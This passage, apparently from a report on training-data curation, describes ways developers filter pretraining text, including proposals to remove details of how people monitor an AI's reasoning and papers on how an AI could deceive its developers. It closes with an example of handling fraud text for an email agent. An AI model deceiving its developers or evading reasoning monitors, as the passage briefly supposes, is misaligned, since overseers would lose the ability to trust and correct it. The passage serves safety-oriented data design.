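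Developers can combine the methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining text. They then trained a separate copy on safety principles and used it as one of two teachers for the final version. Tice and colleagues propose adding good examples, putting existing discussion of misbehaviour in context, and removing only especially harmful details, such as how people monitor an AI's reasoning. Chen and colleagues would go further and consider removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers.

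Developers of an agent that handles email might remove some text about fraud from its training data and keep the rest. Removing working code for stealing passwords would make the agent less able to write such code, without preventing it from doing its job. Removing every fraudulent message would be riskier, because the agent's user will receive some and the agent has to recognise them. Those messages would be more useful with a warning attached, or followed by an example of an assistant that notices the fraud and refuses to send the money.
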